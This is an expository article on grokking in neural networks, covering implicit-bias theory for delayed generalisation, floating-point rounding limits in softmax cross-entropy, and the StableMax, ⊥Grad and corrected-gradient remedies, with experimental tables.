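In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on small arithmetic tasks could reach perfect training accuracy while doing no better than chance on test examples, then suddenly get the test examples right much later in training. This is known as grokking. A standard task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. The training set contains only some of the 9,409 possible pairs.

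Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units. The network had biases only in the first layer, which makes it homogeneous of order 2. They trained it on 40% of the pairs by full-batch gradient descent with cross-entropy and a small weight decay. After a million steps, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was close to chance. By ten million steps, test accuracy had jumped to 100%.

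They explain the delay by two implicit biases that act at different times. Their theorem concerns gradient flow on homogeneous networks with smooth activations. The initial weights are αθ₀, where α is a large number and the network's output at θ₀ is zero, and the loss includes a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² with a small λ. At first, the penalty shrinks the weights by a factor of e^(−λt) while their direction hardly changes. Write the weights at time t as αe^(−λt)(θ₀ + d), where d is a small change. Homogeneity then gives

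f(θ; x) ≈ (αe^(−λt))^L ⟨∇f(θ₀; x), d⟩

With α = 100 and L = 2, the factor in front starts at 10,000, so a tiny d is enough to fit the data. The network therefore behaves like a linear classifier on the fixed features ∇f(θ₀; x), and training finds the maximum margin for those features. On modular addition, such a classifier fits the training pairs but fails on new ones.

The factor shrinks to 1 at time (log α)/λ. From then on, fitting the data requires a substantial change of direction, and soon afterwards the weight direction comes close to a KKT point of the network's own maximum-margin problem. The switch is sharp on this time scale, which explains the sudden jump. Halving λ or squaring α doubles the wait. In the experiments, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump.

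The late bias in this account comes from weight decay rather than from the exponential tail of the loss. Lyu and colleagues prove a matching theorem for the square loss, in which the switch happens at the same time and leads to a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem. They tested it by training a matrix model to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but its error on the other entries dropped only after about a million steps.

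A late bias towards a wide margin does not always improve predictions. Lyu and colleagues show this with a linear classifier whose coefficient for input k is u_k² − v_k². Setting one of u_k and v_k to √c and the other to zero produces a coefficient of size c with the smallest possible squared norm, which is c. Minimising the norm therefore minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, so the late bias favours a wide L1 margin, while the early bias favours a wide L2 margin.

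The first experiment used 256 training examples with 100,000 input features, three of which determined the label. Ignoring constants, the standard bounds require about 100 examples for the L1 solution and 300,000 for the L2 solution. Test accuracy was poor at first, then jumped to 100%. The second experiment used 32 examples from two classes separated by a wide L2 margin. Test accuracy started at 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, a reversal called misgrokking. In both experiments, training moved towards a wider margin, normalised in terms of the network's own weights, and whether this improved test accuracy depended only on the data.

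Grokking can also occur without weight decay, because an exponential-type loss makes the margin grow by itself. Lyu and colleagues repeated the modular addition experiment without weight decay, making the steps larger as the loss fell. Test accuracy rose gradually from almost zero to 100%, so the implicit bias of cross-entropy is enough for this network to learn addition. But the rise took place between training times of 10^100 and 10^10,000, measured as the sum of the step sizes, and gradient descent with ordinary steps would never reach such times.

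### Growing weights and the limits of arithmetic

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that computer arithmetic can stop such a run much earlier. They trained ReLU networks and small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 and similar tasks, using cross-entropy without weight decay. Once a network had fitted its training data, the updates pointed largely along the existing weights, reaching a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

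Prieto and colleagues call movement along the direction of the weights naïve loss minimisation because, in a homogeneous network that has fitted its data, it lowers the cross-entropy without changing any prediction. In the margin theory, a gradient parallel to the weights indicates that their direction has reached a KKT point. A cosine of 0.9 is still some way from parallel, since the part of the update perpendicular to the weights is 0.44 times as long as the whole update. The network could therefore still learn, although much of each update only lengthened the weights.

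Lengthening the weights eventually causes a rounding error. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding a positive number smaller than 2^(−24) to 1 gives exactly 1. To compute the softmax, standard software subtracts the largest score from all the scores. For a correctly classified example, this makes the denominator 1 + e^(−m), where

m = correct score − log(sum of e^(score) over the wrong classes)

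With two classes, m is the ordinary margin. When e^(−m) becomes too small, the denominator rounds to 1. The loss and the gradient for the correct score are then exactly zero, while the gradients for the wrong scores remain positive. The table shows where this happens, according to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026).

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Margin m where rounding sets in | True loss at that margin |
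|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bf16) | 8 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | 0.00000006 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | 10^(−16) |

A two-layer network whose smallest margin is 1 reaches 16.6 once its weights have grown by a factor of only 4.1. That point need not come too early. In the two-point linear example, the smaller margin reaches 16.6 at about t = 16 million, when the normalised margin is 0.879, out of a maximum of 0.894. Modular addition takes far longer, as the experiment without weight decay shows.

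Prieto and colleagues traced the failure to generalise to this rounding error. With 40% of the pairs in the training set, their network stayed at chance on the test pairs. With more training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when a large share of the examples reached the rounding limit. The rise stopped later when they computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic and earlier in 16-bit. Test accuracy also stopped improving when they took a network that was generalising normally and set the gradients for the correct scores to zero from epoch 6,000.

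A second remedy targets the growth of the weights. The optimiser ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that lies along the weights, applying the projection from the MIT group's equations to all the weights at once. Plain gradient flow changes the weights' direction in the same way but also lengthens them, which shrinks later gradients and slows further changes of direction. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without weight decay and with almost no delay after fitting the training data. Growth of the norm was thus an obstacle here. The useful part of training was the change of direction, as the MIT group had argued, but ⊥Grad's explicit constraint achieved it much faster than the hidden constraint in plain gradient flow.

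### StableMax and its polynomial tail

Prieto and colleagues also changed the loss. The softmax turns each score z into e^z and divides by the sum over all classes. StableMax replaces e^z with a function that changes much more slowly:

s(z) = z + 1 if z ≥ 0, and s(z) = 1/(1 − z) if z < 0

The loss is still minus the logarithm of the correct class's share. To find its tail, take two classes with scores z and −z, where z is positive and belongs to the correct class. The margin is u = 2z, and the loss is

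log(1 + s(−z)/s(z)) = log(1 + 1/(1 + u/2)²) ≈ 4/u² for large u

StableMax therefore gives a polynomial-tailed loss. At a margin of 16.6, its slope is about 0.0012, roughly 20,000 times that of the logistic loss, and no term is small enough to be lost to rounding.

The tail depends on the scores themselves as well as their difference. If the correct score is 2 and the wrong one is 1, the StableMax loss is 0.51. Scaling both scores up lowers the loss only towards log 1.5, or 0.41, because the ratio of the two s values tends to 1/2. Homogeneity alone therefore no longer guarantees that larger weights can bring the loss to zero. Training must also keep the wrong scores at or below zero, or make them grow more slowly than the correct one.

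With StableMax and no weight decay, networks generalised on three common grokking tasks, including the modular addition task on which ordinary cross-entropy had left them at chance. Their weight norm rose substantially during training. This kind of delayed generalisation therefore requires neither an exponential tail nor a shrinking norm, and it probably does not require an exact maximum margin. In the two-point linear example, a loss that falls like 1/u² would settle at a normalised margin of 0.816, compared with a maximum of 0.894. Such a solution may still predict well.

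StableMax changes the tail of the loss and removes the rounding error at the same time, so its success does not show that polynomial tails are better. Prieto and colleagues also tested both of their methods in more ordinary settings, training a ResNet-18 on images for 100 epochs and the language model GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text for one epoch, all with weight decay. The table gives accuracies in per cent. For text, accuracy is how often the next token (a word or piece of a word) is among the model's top five predictions.

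| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with softmax | 87.2 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| Cross-entropy with StableMax | 87.0 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 51.9 |
| Softmax with ⊥Grad | 87.2 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 59.6 |

StableMax did clearly worse on the two tasks with the most classes. A likely reason, unrelated to implicit bias, is that it requires much larger scores than softmax for a confident prediction. To give one token out of 50,000 a probability of 90%, softmax requires a score 13 higher than the others, while StableMax requires about 670 for that token and −670 for all the rest. Scores this large are hard to reach for many predictions in a short training run. ⊥Grad, which keeps the exponential tail but stops the weights from growing along their own direction, matched ordinary training more closely and beat it on CIFAR-100.

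### Loss spikes and a corrected cross-entropy

Rounding can also make the weights grow too fast. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for the different scores add up to zero, so gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's class weight vectors. When the gradient for the correct score rounds to zero, the sum is no longer zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average weight vector then drifts away from the average feature vector. The features drift in the opposite direction, which strengthens the effect. Both averages grow exponentially in length, whereas the gradient flow theorems predict logarithmic growth at most.

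Eventually, the drift pushes some margins back below 16.6, and the missing gradients return. By then Adam's running average of squared gradients has become tiny, so the next step is about 50 times larger than the last, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing. Researchers had called these spikes the slingshot mechanism since 2022. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with Adam, full batches and no weight decay, Liu and colleagues saw them in all 20 runs of four architectures, but not in a ResNet-18. Computing just the scores and the loss in 64-bit arithmetic was enough to remove the spikes.

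Barron and colleagues changed how the gradient is calculated to avoid the rounding error. For the correct score, standard software computes the gradient as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, which rounds to zero when the margin m is large. The equivalent expression −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) stays accurate up to a margin of about 88. Because this fix keeps the loss's exponential tail, it separates the effect of rounding errors from the effect of the tail's shape, whereas StableMax changed both at once.

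One test task was to predict a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay. Both versions of cross-entropy reached 61% test accuracy. Around step 1,250, the margin reached 16.6. With the standard version, the loss then spiked and test accuracy fell to 23%, while with the corrected version test accuracy continued to rise to 85%. On a similar task, a³ + b modulo 97, the spike reduced test accuracy from 60% to 21%.

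The rise from 61% to 85% is good evidence that an exponential-type loss can improve predictions late in a run of realistic length. It also suggests that StableMax helped mainly by avoiding the rounding error. But the runs used Adam with its constant set to 10^(−16), which kept the steps large while the gradients shrank. Under plain gradient descent, the margin would have grown far more slowly. The experiment also compared two ways of computing the same loss, so it does not show that another loss would have done worse.

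With weight decay, the margin m stops growing at a level that depends on Adam's constant ε. At equilibrium, the step g/(|g| + ε) must balance weight decay, so the gradient g settles at a size proportional to ε. Since g shrinks like e^(−m), the margin settles near log(1/ε). For the default ε of 10^(−8), this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit. The table shows results in 32-bit arithmetic for a small transformer trained with weight decay on addition modulo 31.

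| Adam's ε | Predicted margin | Corrected loss: margin | Corrected loss: test accuracy (%) | Standard loss: test accuracy (%) | StableMax: test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−8) | 18.4 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| 10^(−12) | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99.6 | 96.4 | 95.6 |
| 10^(−16) | 36.8 | 36.8 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 97.3 |

The corrected loss did best throughout, though the accuracies for the other two varied by several points between runs. Doubling its margin from 17.9 to 36.8 brought no further gain. With weight decay, moving further along the exponential tail therefore does not seem to help, at least on a task where accuracy is already close to 100%.

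Spikes can occasionally help. On modular division, Liu and colleagues found that each spike coincided with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Barron and colleagues suggest that whether a spike helps depends on how the network controls its weights. If a normalisation layer makes the outputs insensitive to the length of most weights, a spike that lengthens them acts like a lower learning rate. With neither normalisation nor weight decay, the spike only damages what the network has learned.

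### Which networks get this far

These experiments used small, noiseless datasets, and most used the full training set at every step. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. Weight decay keeps the weights, and so the outputs, within a finite range, and random variation between small batches makes it unlikely that all examples pass the rounding limit together.

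Even without weight decay, the loss can round to exactly zero on some examples in a long run. Liu and colleagues trained an 11-layer VGG network in batches of 256 images, and after a million steps about half of the examples had a loss of exactly zero. There were no visible spikes, because the other examples still produced gradients. But the outputs grew rapidly, and this growth was much slower once they removed the average of the class weight vectors. Some of the late growth in such a network therefore comes from rounding and not from the implicit bias of the loss.

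The margin theorems require a model to separate its training data, and a language model that reads its text only once is far from doing so. In the experiment by Prieto and colleagues, GPT-2 small made a single pass over Wikipedia text, and for about 40% of the tokens in the validation text, the right answer was not among its top five guesses. Text is also noisy in the sense of Wu and colleagues, since several different words can follow the same passage. In a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so the average loss on incoming batches already measures performance on new text, and there is no long phase of training after a perfect fit.

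Individual tokens can nevertheless have very large margins. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million weights on web text, without weight decay. About 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many came from fixed phrases, such as the "org" in "example.org". Greater precision did not slow the growth of the outputs here. After 100,000 steps, the average score was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit one. Liu and colleagues attribute the growth to the unequal frequencies of words, which give the output layer's weight vectors a large common component even without rounding errors.
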